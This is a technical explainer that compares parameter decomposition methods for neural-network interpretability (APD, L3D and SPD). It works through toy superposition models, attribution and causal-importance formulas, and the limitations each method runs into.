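The remaining premise, that the shortest description is the right one, seems the weakest, because the length depends on how the network is divided into layers. Suppose one layer uses a rank-one matrix to add u(v·x) to the residual stream, where u and v are orthogonal. Another network could add half of this in one layer and half in the next. The second layer would compute the same v·x, because adding a multiple of u does not change it, so the final result would be identical. But the total rank would be two, so describing the same computation would take α more bits.

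Braun and colleagues concede this and would prefer a measure that ignores layer boundaries. They speculate that a version of the local learning coefficient, which measures how far weights can vary without affecting performance, might work. Bushnaq and colleagues raise the more general problem that a short list of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short account of the computation those weights carry out. They have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is. The principle also doesn't guarantee that only one decomposition reaches the minimum.

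### Hard cases

A neuron-by-neuron description treats each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights as one component. These components sum to the MLP's weights, and each has rank one in each of the two weight matrices. Suppose twenty neurons share one job, all reading the same direction and writing the same direction. With 1,000 components and α = 8, describing them separately takes 20 × 26 = 520 bits. A single component containing all twenty still has rank one in each matrix, so it takes only 26 bits. If a neuron does a job by itself, the two descriptions coincide, as they should.

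Filan proposed making each layer a component. Sharkey answered that this would be the best description only if every neuron were active for every input, in which case the whole network would reduce to one linear map. Suppose half of a three-layer network handles one kind of input and half handles another. Splitting each layer in two gives six components, of which any input needs three. This halves the total rank of the components used for each input, and identifying those components takes only three more bits.

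The components depend on the data as much as on the network. Filan imagined decomposing a car and worried that the steering wheel and speedometer would merge into one component, since both operate whenever the car is moving. Sharkey agreed that separating two mechanisms requires situations where they can be told apart. A decomposition found on a narrow set of inputs may therefore combine parts that a broader set would separate.

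A "cat or car" component is one the network needs whenever a cat or a car appears. Braun and colleagues say that the conditions should produce separate cat and car components, unless the network has a mechanism specifically for the combination. The formula usually gives the same result. If the separate components each have rank one and the merged component has rank two, merging uses α extra bits on every input that contains only a cat or only a car.

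But two rank-one matrices sometimes add up to another rank-one matrix, and then merging them wastes nothing. This happens in the toy model when it stores four features in two opposed pairs. If column 1 is w and column 2 is −w, the component containing both is the outer product of w with (1, −1, 0, 0), which has rank one. The formula then favours a "feature 1 or feature 2" component, because merging both pairs reduces the number of components from four to two, which saves one bit per index. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in language models, where some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs depending on whether the input pointed along the read direction or against it. To encourage such pairs to separate, they added a penalty on how often a subcomponent is needed.

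The last case is a layer that applies one linear map to d dimensions, all of which matter on every input. A transcoder would be prone to feature splitting here. Braun and colleagues argue that a parameter decomposition would produce a single d-dimensional component, because with more components the sum would no longer equal the original weights. If this were right, parameter faithfulness would be enough to prevent feature splitting.

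It isn't enough, as a two-dimensional example shows. Take a layer that returns its input unchanged, and suppose that inputs lie along four lines through the origin, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. For each line, let u be a vector of length 1 along it. The rank-one component uuᵀ returns any input on that line unchanged. The four components sum to twice the identity matrix, so adding a fifth component equal to minus the identity makes the total equal the identity, as required. The fifth component is not needed for any input. Describing the computation on each input therefore takes one rank-one component out of five, or 10.3 bits, compared with 16 bits for the accurate description of the layer as a single rank-two map.

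Braun and colleagues describe the same kind of loophole in their appendix, where a leftover component makes an unrelated set of components sum to the right weights. Mechanistic faithfulness is needed to close it, because ablating the fifth component while keeping the other four doubles the output. Bushnaq and colleagues now credit mechanistic faithfulness, rather than the requirement that components sum to the right weights, with preventing feature splitting.

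## Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

The column components of the toy model were easy to write down because its task was known in advance. APD looks for such components by training C randomly initialized parameter components until they roughly satisfy parameter faithfulness, minimality and simplicity. A component may begin with nonzero entries in every layer, and training has to remove the unnecessary ones. Braun and colleagues do not decompose the biases, which they treat as one extra component that is always in use.

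### One training step

Each step runs a batch of inputs through the network twice. The first run uses all the weights, and its purpose is to estimate how much each component matters for each input. This takes gradients, which measure how fast an output changes as each weight changes. From these, APD calculates an attribution for component c on input x:

A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) Σ_o ( Σ_l,i,j (∂f_o/∂θ_l,i,j) P_c,l,i,j )² ]

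Here f_o is output number o, d is the number of outputs, and l, i and j index the weight matrices, their rows and their columns. The inner sum multiplies each gradient by the component's entry for that weight. It estimates how much removing the component would change the output, assuming the gradient stayed constant throughout the removal. Taking the root mean square of these estimates over the outputs gives a single number. Measuring the effects exactly would need a separate forward pass for every combination of ablated components.

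In the hand-set pentagon with only feature 1 fully on, the inner sum for Z₁ and output 1 is 2.894, because the network uses W twice and Z₁ contributes 1.447 each time. The other outputs have zero gradient because ReLU sets them to zero. The attribution of Z₁ is therefore √(2.894²/5), or 1.29, and the other four components have attributions of zero.

APD then uses a rule called batch top-k to keep only the components with the largest attributions. It ranks all the attributions in the batch together and keeps the largest ones, an average of k per input. With 2,048 inputs and k = 1, it keeps the 2,048 largest attributions, so one input may use three components and another none.

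On the second run, each input passes through a network whose weights are the sum of its selected components, which the previous section called κ(x). The minimality loss is the distance between this network's output and the target model's:

L_minimality = D(f(x, θ*), f(x, κ(x)))

The number of components in use isn't part of this loss. The choice of k fixes that number, and training makes the selected components perform as well as they can. Sharkey explained to Filan why this should lead to a single component handling each feature. If two components each handle part of the same feature, one of them will usually have a slightly larger attribution. That component will be in the top k more often, so training will improve it more, and the difference in attribution will grow.

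Two other losses complete the objective:

L = L_faithfulness + β L_minimality + α L_simplicity

The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the target model's weights and the sum of all the components, whether or not they are in the top k. The simplicity loss is a substitute for rank, which gradient descent cannot minimise directly because rank changes in jumps. It raises each singular value of the top k components' weight matrices to a power p of at most 1 and adds up the results. For a single matrix, this sum is the Schatten norm raised to the power p.

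This penalty favours low-rank matrices. For example, the squared entries of a rank-two matrix with singular values 1 and 1 sum to 2, as do those of a rank-one matrix with singular value 1.414. But with p = 1, the penalty is 2 for the rank-two matrix and 1.414 for the rank-one matrix. Computing singular values at every step would be slow, so APD stores each matrix as a sum of outer products uvᵀ and uses the length of u times the length of v in place of each singular value.

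Unlike rank, the substitute depends on the scale of a component's entries. Halving every entry leaves the rank unchanged but lowers the penalty, so the simplicity loss also pushes components to shrink.

Matching only the final output may let components produce the right answer through different computations from the target model's. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues therefore also trained the second run to reproduce activations inside the network. They didn't want to match every activation, because theories of computation in superposition predict that unused components add noise that a later nonlinearity removes. They describe how much to match internal activations as an open problem.

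### Recovering the columns

The first test used the toy model of superposition, in its five-feature version and in a larger one with 40 features in 10 dimensions. Both target models were trained, unlike the hand-set pentagon, and each feature was active on 5% of inputs. The correct decomposition had one component for each column of W.

Braun and colleagues compared each column of W with the same column in the component that best matched its direction. They report the cosine of the angle between the two columns, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and the ratio of their lengths.

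| Target model | Average cosine | Average length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

The directions are almost exactly right, since cosines of 0.998 and 0.996 correspond to angles of about 4 and 5 degrees. But these scores don't prove that APD separated the columns, because a single component equal to W would score 1 on both measures. The plot of the five-feature decomposition is better evidence, since it shows that each component consists mainly of one column.

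The lengths are 7 to 11% too short, although the components still add up to W. For a column of length 1.203, as in the hand-set pentagon, a ratio of 0.893 leaves about 0.13 to come from components meant for other columns, so those components also contain a small part of that column.

Braun and colleagues suspect that the minimality and simplicity losses conflict, and that interference makes the conflict worse. The pentagon with features 1 and 3 on, where the only nonzero output is the mistaken 0.447 for feature 2, shows how this could happen. Z₂ has an attribution of 0.40, while Z₁ and Z₃ have 0.20 each, so the component with the highest attribution is for a feature that is off. If only the top two components are kept, to match the number of features that are on, the output is 1 for either feature 1 or feature 3 and 0 for every other feature. Components can reduce such errors by including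 small amounts of one another's columns.

Even this result was hard to get in the five-feature model. Braun and colleagues had to take the gradients from the sum of the components instead of from the target model, a change that didn't help elsewhere. Sharkey told Filan that vectors in two dimensions have little room to move past one another during training. He said the larger model was easier but still "pretty hard".

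### One hundred functions from fifty neurons

The toy model of superposition mainly stores and retrieves features. To test APD on something closer to computation, Braun and colleagues designed a network that has to calculate more functions than it has neurons, which they call compressed computation. It receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, each nonzero for 1% of inputs, and has to return

y = x + ReLU(x)

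for every one of them. A fixed random matrix first spreads the 100 numbers over a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. An MLP with 50 neurons reads from the stream and adds its result back, and the transpose of the random matrix turns the stream into 100 outputs. The stream carries x through to the output almost unchanged, so the MLP's job is to supply ReLU(x).

The trained network used several neurons for each of the 100 functions and computed them all about equally well, but not very precisely. When input 42 was 1, for example, the output was about 1.6 instead of 2. The network's average loss was still lower than that of the obvious strategy, which is to give 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignore the rest.

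APD had to find 100 components in the MLP's weights, one for each function. Braun and colleagues started with 130 because some components "die" in training, meaning that APD never selects them for any input. To check the result, they measured each neuron's contribution to each function by multiplying how strongly the input affects the neuron by how strongly the neuron affects the matching output. They found a component for every function that used much the same neurons as the target model, though again with some shrinkage. APD also divided the MLP's output matrix by function, which its developers later considered a mistake.

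A component that matches a function should also be unnecessary when that function's input is zero. Braun and colleagues tested this by ablating a random 50 of the 100 components and comparing the output with the target model's. In some runs they always kept the components for the nonzero inputs, and in others they always ablated them. The error stayed fairly low when they kept these components, and with only input 42 nonzero, the output hardly changed shape. The error was much higher when they ablated them.

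The errors in both kinds of run formed two peaks because some components also partly implement a second function. Suppose component A computes most of the output for an input and component B computes the rest. If the test keeps A and ablates 50 other components at random, it ablates B about half the time, and the error is higher in those runs. If the test ablates A, the error is lower in the runs that keep B. Most components had therefore specialised, but not completely.

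Much of this comes from the choice of k. Inputs have one nonzero number on average, which makes k = 1 the natural setting, but the count varies, and roughly half the batches have more nonzero numbers than k = 1 allows components. Training with k = 1 therefore favors components that perform two functions each. Braun and colleagues chose k = 1.28 to avoid this. Most batches then had spare components, which APD used by splitting some functions among several components. When they allowed only one component per input, the error was large for a sizeable minority of functions. Retraining with k = 1 made that problem less common but produced more components that fully performed two functions.

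### Does the network compute in superposition?

The experiment succeeds only if the target model has 100 separate functions to find. Braun and colleagues were cautious about this, so they used the term "compressed computation" instead of "computation in superposition". *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026) traced the network's advantage to an unintended feature of its design.

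The accident comes from the random matrix, whose 100 directions are not quite at right angles. The dot product of two random directions in 1,000 dimensions is typically about 0.03, so a little of every input leaks into every output through the residual stream. The MLP has to correct this leakage as well as supply ReLU(x), so its task is to compute ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the correction. Bhagat and colleagues found that the network's advantage over the one-neuron-per-function strategy grew with the size of M and vanished when they removed M. Shi and colleagues note in their survey that the advantage also disappeared when a network trained with M continued training without it.

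This weakens APD's result but doesn't overturn it. The components still matched how the target model's neurons handle each input, regardless of why the model learned those weights. But the network is no longer good evidence that APD can separate functions computed in superposition, because the network probably doesn't contain any.

A small change to the training does produce them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. This penalises a few large errors much more heavily than many small ones, so ignoring half the functions leads to a high loss. Their network uses 5 to 7 neurons for each function, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 functions. They also worked out how it operates. Three numbers and a list of which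 neurons serve which function are enough to rebuild a network with about 1.1 times the original's loss. This gives parameter decomposition a test of this kind with a known answer, which it lacked when APD appeared.

### Functions spread over two layers

APD uses full-length components partly because a mechanism may span several layers. To test this, Braun and colleagues kept the same task and random matrix but split the 50 neurons evenly between two consecutive MLPs. They started with 200 components and expected about 100 to die.

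APD again found components that each performed one function, and these components included neurons from both layers. Random ablation gave much the same results as before. However, more components performed two functions, and some functions still required several components. Requiring each component to have rank one in each layer largely fixed both problems, because a rank-one component could not also perform a second function. This suggests that APD's components had more freedom than necessary.

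APD did less well on a fourth network, described in an appendix. Braun and colleagues set its weights by hand so that 40 neurons in two layers approximated four wavy curves, with ten neurons for each curve and a switch to turn each one on. No two curves shared a neuron, so the correct decomposition was obvious. APD found roughly the right four components, but small changes in its settings made the results diverge, and the published example is the best of many runs. Even in that run, some components had weights where the target model had none, and some were missing weights that appeared in other components instead. The selected components still reproduced the four curves almost perfectly, so a close match in outputs did not guarantee that the components were right.

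### Why the method stalled

APD never scaled beyond networks of this size, partly because it needs too much memory. Every component is as long as the target model's parameter vector, so C components need C times as much memory as the model. If the number of components has to grow in proportion to the number of weights, N, memory use grows as N². Braun and colleagues call this the very worst case, but memory is a problem even with far fewer components. For a language model with 67 million weights, 10,000 components would contain 670 billion numbers, or about 2.7 terabytes at four bytes each.

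The attributions also take a lot of computation, because each output needs its own backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. The toy networks have at most 100 outputs, but a language model has one for each token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands. Braun and colleagues thought a randomised estimate might need only a single pass. They also argued that sparse dictionaries could take even more computation, since explaining a whole network would require one for every layer. Even if that is true, researchers can learn something from a dictionary trained on just one layer of a large model.

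Another obstacle is that someone has to choose k before training, although the number of components an input needs is one of the things a decomposition should reveal. Sharkey told Filan that they had searched for values of k that gave the known right answer. Nobody can do that with a network whose mechanisms are unknown. The settings that worked do not suggest a rule either:

| Target model | Average number of inputs on | k | β (minimality) | α (simplicity) |
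|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.25 | 0.211 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 2 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 functions, one layer | 1 | 1.28 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 functions, two layers | 1 | 1.28 | 2 | 7 |

In the 40-feature model, the best setting allowed half as many components as there were active features, while in the 100-function models it allowed 28% more components than active functions. Braun and colleagues did not test these settings systematically and think that more uniform ones might have worked. They found that the loss weights α and β affected the outcome a lot, k somewhat less, and the learning rate and length of training only a little. When Filan asked what happened if the number of components was slightly wrong, Sharkey recalled that training sometimes missed a few features and sometimes failed altogether.

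Braun and colleagues hoped that this sensitivity would decrease in larger networks, where features interfere less. Results on the 40-feature model gave this some support, but Bushnaq and colleagues report in the SPD paper that APD struggled with more than two layers. It also failed on a five-feature model with an identity matrix inserted between W and Wᵀ, which doesn't change what the network computes.

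They blame part of the instability on the top-k rule. A tiny change in an attribution can move a component into or out of the selection, which makes the loss jump. A component outside the selection also gets no correction from the minimality loss, even if it was wrongly excluded. Braun and colleagues had tried penalising all the attributions instead of selecting the largest, but this worked less well, for reasons they didn't understand.

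The last problem is that the attributions can be inaccurate. They use gradients, which describe the effect of a very small change, to estimate the effect of ablation, which is a large change. In the pentagon with feature 1 on, the gradient estimate is that removing Z₁ will lower output 1 by 2.894, but the output only falls from 1 to its minimum of 0. This error is harmless because Z₁ still ranks first.

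Gradient attributions can also severely underestimate a component's importance. Sharkey's example was an attention head that gives nearly all its attention to one token. Suppose the head is choosing between two tokens with scores of 10 and 0. Softmax, the function that turns scores into shares, gives the first token 0.99995 of the attention. The gradient estimate is that setting the score of 10 to 0 would lower that share by about 0.0005, but the share would actually fall to 0.5. A component responsible for the score would therefore seem irrelevant and would probably not be among the top k. APD would then train other components to do the same computation. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that such systematic errors can be catastrophic for a method that has to find very specific vectors in parameter space.

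## Local Loss Landscape Decomposition

Chrisman and colleagues designed L3D to find directions in parameter space along which a small change to the weights alters the output on some inputs and leaves it almost unchanged on others. They call these directions subnetworks. L3D relies on gradients, as does APD, which uses them to estimate the effect of removing a component.

The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. According to this theory, the weights of a large network can move in many directions without affecting overall performance. Chrisman and colleagues assume that they can move in even more directions without affecting performance on any one kind of input, because the network doesn't need all its weights to process it. A mechanism should then show up as a direction that matters for the inputs on which the network uses that mechanism, and for few others.

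### From an input to a gradient

Outputs can change in many ways, so L3D needs something to measure a change against. For each input x, it takes a reference output y_r and computes the divergence D (mean squared error or KL divergence) between it and the network's own output. It then takes the gradient of this divergence with respect to the weights, at their trained values W₀:

g = ∇_W D(f(x, W), y_r) at W = W₀

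The gradient has one entry for every weight. If the weights move a small distance δ along a direction v of length 1, then

D(W₀ + δv) ≈ D(W₀) + δ(v·g)

The dot product v·g therefore gives the rate at which moving along v brings the output closer to the reference or further from it. If g is a sum of a few directions, a small move perpendicular to all of them barely changes D.

Chrisman and colleagues chose the network's output for another, randomly chosen input as the reference. They also considered a uniform output, which ignores what the network normally produces, and an average output, which the network might never produce. All three seemed to work in early tests. Because D is a single number, each pair needs only one backward pass, while APD needs one for every output.

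### One feature in the pentagon

With feature 1 fully on, the hand-set pentagon returns (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Let the reference be (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), the output for feature 3. The mean squared error changes at a rate of 0.4 with output 1 and −0.4 with output 3. But output 3 was −1.618 before ReLU, so no small change to the weights can affect it. Only output 1 matters, and before ReLU it equals w₁·w₁ + b, where w₁ is the first column of W. The gradient of w₁·w₁ is 2w₁, so the gradient of D with respect to W is

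first row (0.962, 0, 0, 0, 0) and second row (0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The gradient is nonzero only at the top-left weight and equals 0.8 times Z₁, the component for feature 1 in the column split. In the rotated network, the same calculation gives (0.778, 0.566) in the first column, so the gradient rotates with the column.

An all-zero reference would give the same gradient, and a reference with feature 1 at half strength would give a shorter gradient in the same direction. Each of the other four features gives a gradient along its own column, so five directions are enough to rebuild all these gradients with one coefficient each. L3D also decomposes the biases, which this example leaves out.

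Trained weights also give small gradient entries outside column 1. With the length and bias that Chen, Lau and colleagues calculated, the outputs for features 2 and 5 are slightly above zero when feature 1 is on, so the gradient for an all-zero reference has entries in columns 2 and 5 that are about 6% as large as those in column 1.

### Learning the directions

Real networks don't come with a list of features, so L3D has to learn the directions from a large collection of gradients. It trains two matrices. V_in has one row for each direction and turns a gradient into a list of coefficients, and V_out has one column for each direction and turns the coefficients back into a gradient:

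g ≈ V_out Λ V_in g

Λ is a diagonal matrix that keeps the largest coefficients, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. The arrangement is a sparse autoencoder with gradients in place of activations. Training minimises the length of the error relative to the length of the gradient:

L = ‖g − V_out Λ V_in g‖ / ‖g‖

After every update, L3D rescales each column of V_out to length 1. These columns are the directions it reports.

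L3D's sparsity rule is batch top-k, as in APD, but k is a fraction of all the coefficients in a batch. Chrisman and colleagues used k = 0.1 throughout. With 32 inputs and five directions, a batch has 160 coefficients and L3D keeps 16, an average of half a direction per input. With 100 directions, it keeps an average of ten per input.

To save memory, L3D stores each direction as a Tucker decomposition. For a matrix, this has the form AGBᵀ, where G is a small core matrix and A and B are tall and narrow. With a 25 by 25 core, a direction for a 250 by 250 matrix takes 13,125 numbers instead of 62,500 and has rank at most 25. The same method works for the four-dimensional weight tensors in convolutional networks. The user has to choose this limit on the rank before training, whereas APD's simplicity loss is meant to reduce the rank during training.

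### Four toy models

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four small networks in which they knew what each direction should do. The error in the table is L, the share of the gradient's length that the chosen directions did not reconstruct.

| Target model | Directions | Rank | Error | What the directions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features stored in 2 dimensions | 5 | 1 | 19% | One feature each |
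| 10 inputs, each output a weighted sum of them | 10 | 1 | 6.4% | One input each |
| 30 inputs, switched on in groups of five | 8 | 3 | – | One group each, with two unused |
| 5 inputs, each output the square of one | 5 | 2 | 32% | One input each |

In the first model, the directions lined up almost exactly with the features' encoding directions, though some had the opposite sign. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the 19% error to interference when several features are on. The pentagon supports this explanation, because the error on such inputs can be high even when the directions are correct. With features 1 and 2 on and an all-zero reference, the gradient in each of their columns points along w₁ + w₂, 36 degrees away from the column. The best combination of the two correct directions leaves out 59% of this gradient's length. With features 1 and 3 on, the best combination of the correct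 directions for features 1, 2 and 3 leaves out 87%.

The second model tests circuit superposition, Chrisman and colleagues' term for mechanisms sharing weights. Its outputs are AX, where X is the list of inputs and A is a matrix of random numbers between 0 and 3. The weights leading to each output must serve all ten inputs, so the correct directions overlap. To check the result, Chrisman and colleagues multiplied the encoding and decoding weights within each direction and compared the products with A. The products closely matched A (r² = 0.92), although a direction of length 1 can recover the entries of A only up to an unknown scale. This is the strongest of the four results because it checks the weights within each direction as well as which inputs the direction responds to.

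The third model is a less convincing test of higher-rank mechanisms. Five inputs that switch on together should form a mechanism of rank five, but rank-one directions rebuilt the gradients nearly as well as rank-five ones. One reason may be that a single coefficient can only scale a direction, whatever its rank, so it cannot capture five inputs whose strengths vary separately. L3D found the right groups, but the experiment doesn't show that it can find a mechanism's rank. L3D also needed two spare directions, since training without them often got stuck.

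The fourth model has four hidden layers and computes squares, so its response to a change in the weights is much less regular. Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of the 32% error to k, which allowed only half a direction per input. They also varied the number of rank-one directions. With three, L3D represented only three of the five inputs. With ten and fifteen, the error fell and the directions still matched single inputs, but only a few of the extra directions were unused, so some inputs must have had several directions. This resembles feature splitting, which nothing in the objective prevents.

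### Moving the weights

Chrisman and colleagues also tested the directions with larger parameter changes. They replaced W with W + δv for one direction v at a time and measured how much each output changed on 1,000 inputs. In the five-feature model, most of the change was in the output for the matching feature, with small effects on features that interfere with it. Moving far enough along v turned the matching feature's output off completely.

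In the squaring model, the matching output again changed much more than the others. Large steps began to affect other outputs, but the ratio stayed high, and moving along two directions at once mostly had separate effects. These results are encouraging because nothing in training required them. However, the networks were tiny, and Chrisman and colleagues report no such test on their two larger models.

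### A language model and an image classifier

The larger models were mobilenet-v3-small, a convolutional image classifier, and a language model with 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. To limit the computation, Chrisman and colleagues decomposed one middle block of each into 100 directions. For each direction, they averaged the coefficient over ten reference outputs, then listed the inputs with the largest averages and the outputs most sensitive to that direction.

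Chrisman and colleagues decomposed an attention block in the language model into 100 directions, with an error of 40%. One direction mattered most after "Thank", where the next word is "you", and another after "Once upon". A third was relevant where a story introduces a second character, as in "Lily and". Others were less uniform, such as one that responded both to characters who looked "at each" other and to characters shaking their heads. This may be a single mechanism for finishing stock phrases or two unrelated ones. The researchers judged most of the directions interpretable but left readers to label them, and they used no comparison method or scoring procedure.

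They chose a middle block so that the directions wouldn't simply match particular next tokens, but many of the example directions do. The objective may encourage this because each gradient depends on the difference between two output distributions, so inputs with the same confident prediction tend to have related gradients even if the block contributes to those predictions in different ways.

For the image classifier, the error in reconstructing the gradients was lower, at 23%, but the directions were harder to interpret. Some seemed to respond to animal faces, colours or backgrounds, and 40% were never used.

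### A direction of change and a part of the weights

L3D has no parameter faithfulness condition. Its directions have to reconstruct gradients, but they don't have to sum to the target model's weights. They would do so only by accident, because each has length 1 and an arbitrary sign. A perfect result for the pentagon would be Z₁ to Z₅, each divided by its length of 1.203 and possibly multiplied by −1.

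Removing a component requires knowing how far to move the weights along its direction, and the direction alone doesn't give that distance. In the pentagon, moving column 1 back by 1.203 sets it to zero, which is an ablation. Moving it back by 2.406 instead turns it into −w₁. When feature 1 is on, its output is then 1 again, and the outputs for features 3 and 4 rise from 0 to 0.724. The dot product of W with the direction gives the correct distance here because the five components are orthogonal in parameter space. That doesn't work when mechanisms overlap, as they do in the second toy model.

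A direction of change that L3D finds may not correspond to any existing part of the network. For example, a network with two weights might compute y = 3x₁ + 0x₂. It returns 0 on the input (0, 1) and 3 on a reference input of (1, 0). The squared error between these outputs is 9, and its gradient is 0 for the first weight and −6 for the second. L3D would therefore find a direction for x₂, even though the weight on x₂ is zero. Changing that weight would change the output, but ablating it has no effect because it is already zero, so an ablation-based method would not need a component for it.

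L3D can also make the opposite error. In the attention head where APD's attributions were wrong, a direction responsible for the higher score would barely affect the gradient, so L3D could easily miss it.

Bushnaq and colleagues draw this contrast in the SPD paper, which two of L3D's three authors co-wrote. SPD's components must be "ablatable to zero", and training checks this by ablating them in various combinations instead of relying on a local approximation. They also describe APD as the only method proposed up to then for linear parameter decomposition, in which components sum to the weights. In their later work on a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues include L3D among parameter decomposition methods, but they apply the term "ablation-based" only to APD and its successors.

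Chrisman and colleagues consider L3D's reliance on local gradients a basic challenge. They hope that random references average out some irregularities, but concede that gradients may describe certain directions badly. They suspect that local methods work as well as they do because today's networks have more weights than they need. If a future training method packed mechanisms together more tightly, L3D might stop working. They also question their definition of a circuit, because it might exclude a mechanism that supports every output.

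### Later work with gradients

L3D has had less influence on parameter decomposition than APD. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) describes both lines of work but extends SPD. In related work outside parameter decomposition, *ELROND* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on gradients from image-generating diffusion models and uses its decoder weights as directions for changing what the images show.

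The closest parallel in language models is *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026). Rosser fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 instructions and responses, training only 2.2 million added weights. For each example, Rosser computed the gradient of the ordinary training loss, which uses no reference output. Rosser then rescaled the gradients so that the weights to which the loss is most sensitive would not dominate, and learned 500 directions such that each gradient could be rebuilt from a few of them.

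Moving the weights along one of these directions raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving them the other way lowered it to zero. This is a much larger model than Chrisman and colleagues perturbed, but the change was not selective. Only about 60 of the 100 test questions invited a list, so at 94% the model must also have produced lists for most of the neutral ones. Most of the directions also did poorly on Rosser's measure of how similar the original gradients were among the examples that used each direction most. Only 43 of the 500 had an average cosine similarity above 0.1.

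Bushnaq and colleagues propose, as future work, projecting training gradients onto the subcomponents of a decomposition that does sum to the weights. Each update would then appear as a mixture of strengthening, weakening or altering existing subcomponents and creating new ones, which might give some idea of what a training step teaches the model.

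## Stochastic Parameter Decomposition and causal importance

SPD ablates parts of the network and measures whether the output changes, whereas APD and L3D rely on gradients. It can't test every combination of parts, so it trains small networks to predict which parts an input needs and checks the predictions with random ablations.

### What causal importance measures

SPD works with subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of single weight matrices. A subcomponent's causal importance on a given input is a number g from 0 to 1 that marks how far one can scale the subcomponent down before the output changes. If g is 0, one can ablate it partly or completely without changing the output. If g is 0.95, one can ablate it by up to 5%, and if g is 1, any reduction changes the output.

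The definition covers all the subcomponents together. If m_c is the mask on subcomponent c, Bushnaq and colleagues require that

output with masks m ≈ output of the target model, whenever g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1 for every c

Suppose two subcomponents perform the same function and the network needs only one of them. Ablating either one alone doesn't change the output, but ablating both does, so they cannot both have an importance of 0. The condition holds if one has an importance of 1 and the other 0. A subcomponent can therefore be causally important for an output even if ablating it alone wouldn't change that output.

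Causal importance also differs from activation. In their later work on a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues define a subcomponent's activation as the length of its write direction u times the dot product of its read direction v with the incoming activations. This measures how strongly the subcomponent writes, whether or not anything later uses the result. The hand-set pentagon shows the difference if its decoding matrix Wᵀ is treated as a separate matrix with one subcomponent for each output. When only feature 1 is on, the subcomponents for outputs 1, 2 and 3 have activations of 1.447, 0.447 and −1.171. Ablating the first lowers output 1 from 1 to 0, so its importance is 1. The bias and ReLU keep outputs 2 and 3 at 0 however much their subcomponents are ablated, so both importances are 0.

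The attention head for which APD gave misleading results, with scores of 10 and 0 for two tokens, shows how causal importance differs from gradient attribution. With a mask m on the component responsible for the score of 10, the first token's share of the attention is 1/(1 + e^(−10m)). The share is still 0.993 when m is 0.5, but it falls to 0.5 when m is 0. If a share of 0.99 counts as unchanged, the component's causal importance is about 0.46. The gradient at m = 1 is close to zero because the curve is flat there, so it doesn't reflect the drop at smaller values of m.

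### Subcomponents, importances and masks

SPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of C rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

The user chooses the number of subcomponents, C, which can exceed the rank of W, so the pentagon's rank-two matrix can have five subcomponents. As in APD, a faithfulness loss penalises the squared difference between W and the sum of the subcomponents, and the biases are not decomposed.

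A subcomponent needs far less memory than one of APD's components, because it consists of two vectors. The later decomposition of the 67-million-parameter language model used 38,912 subcomponents. Together they contain fewer than 150 million numbers, about as many as five full-length APD components covering the same matrices.

Each subcomponent has its own importance network, a small MLP that receives a single number, v·a, where a is the vector of activations entering the matrix. In most experiments, this network had one hidden layer of 16 neurons. Its output is clipped to between 0 and 1 to give g. Because clipping would make the gradient zero outside that range, SPD leaves a slope of 0.01 below 0 when it makes the masks and above 1 when it calculates the penalty.

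Bushnaq and colleagues chose this design because it was cheap, and think that any other way of predicting importance would be legitimate. A very complex encoder in a sparse autoencoder raises doubts about whether the network really represents the features it finds. An importance network has less influence on the explanation, because it only sets the lower limit for a mask. SPD then draws the mask at random:

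m = g + (1 − g)r, with r drawn uniformly from 0 to 1

A subcomponent with g = 1 always has a mask of 1, while one with g = 0 has a mask drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The masked subcomponents replace the target model's matrices, and SPD compares the resulting output with the original.

The full objective has four losses:

L = L_faithfulness + β₁L_stochastic + β₂L_layerwise + β₃L_importance

L_stochastic measures how much the output changes when SPD masks every matrix at once. This signal is noisy, so L_layerwise adds the same comparison with one matrix masked at a time. One random draw per input was enough. With these losses alone, the importance networks could return 1 for everything, because the masks would then all be 1 and nothing would be ablated. L_importance prevents this by penalizing the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, where p is a positive exponent.

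### One training step

The following illustration uses made-up importances for the hand-set pentagon with features 1 and 2 fully on. It assumes that the subcomponents already match the columns of W. It masks W but not the decoding matrix, as in the layerwise loss. It omits columns 4 and 5 because they behave like column 3.

| Subcomponent | Importance g | Random r | Mask m | Slope of the output error | Slope of the penalty |
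|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column 1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.95 | −0.101 | +0.003 |
| Column 2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.70 | −0.226 | +0.003 |
| Column 3 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0 | +0.003 |

The target model returns 1.447 for both features and 0 for the rest. With these masks, the outputs are 1.241 for feature 1 and 0.991 for feature 2, a mean squared error of 0.050. Each slope is the rate at which a loss changes as g rises. For columns 1 and 2, raising the importance reduces the error much more than it adds to the penalty, so training raises both importances. Column 3 multiplies a feature that is off, so its mask has no effect on the output. Only the penalty affects its importance, so training lowers it. The penalty's slope is 0.003 because Bushnaq and colleagues used p = 1 and β₃ = 0.003 for the trained version of this model.

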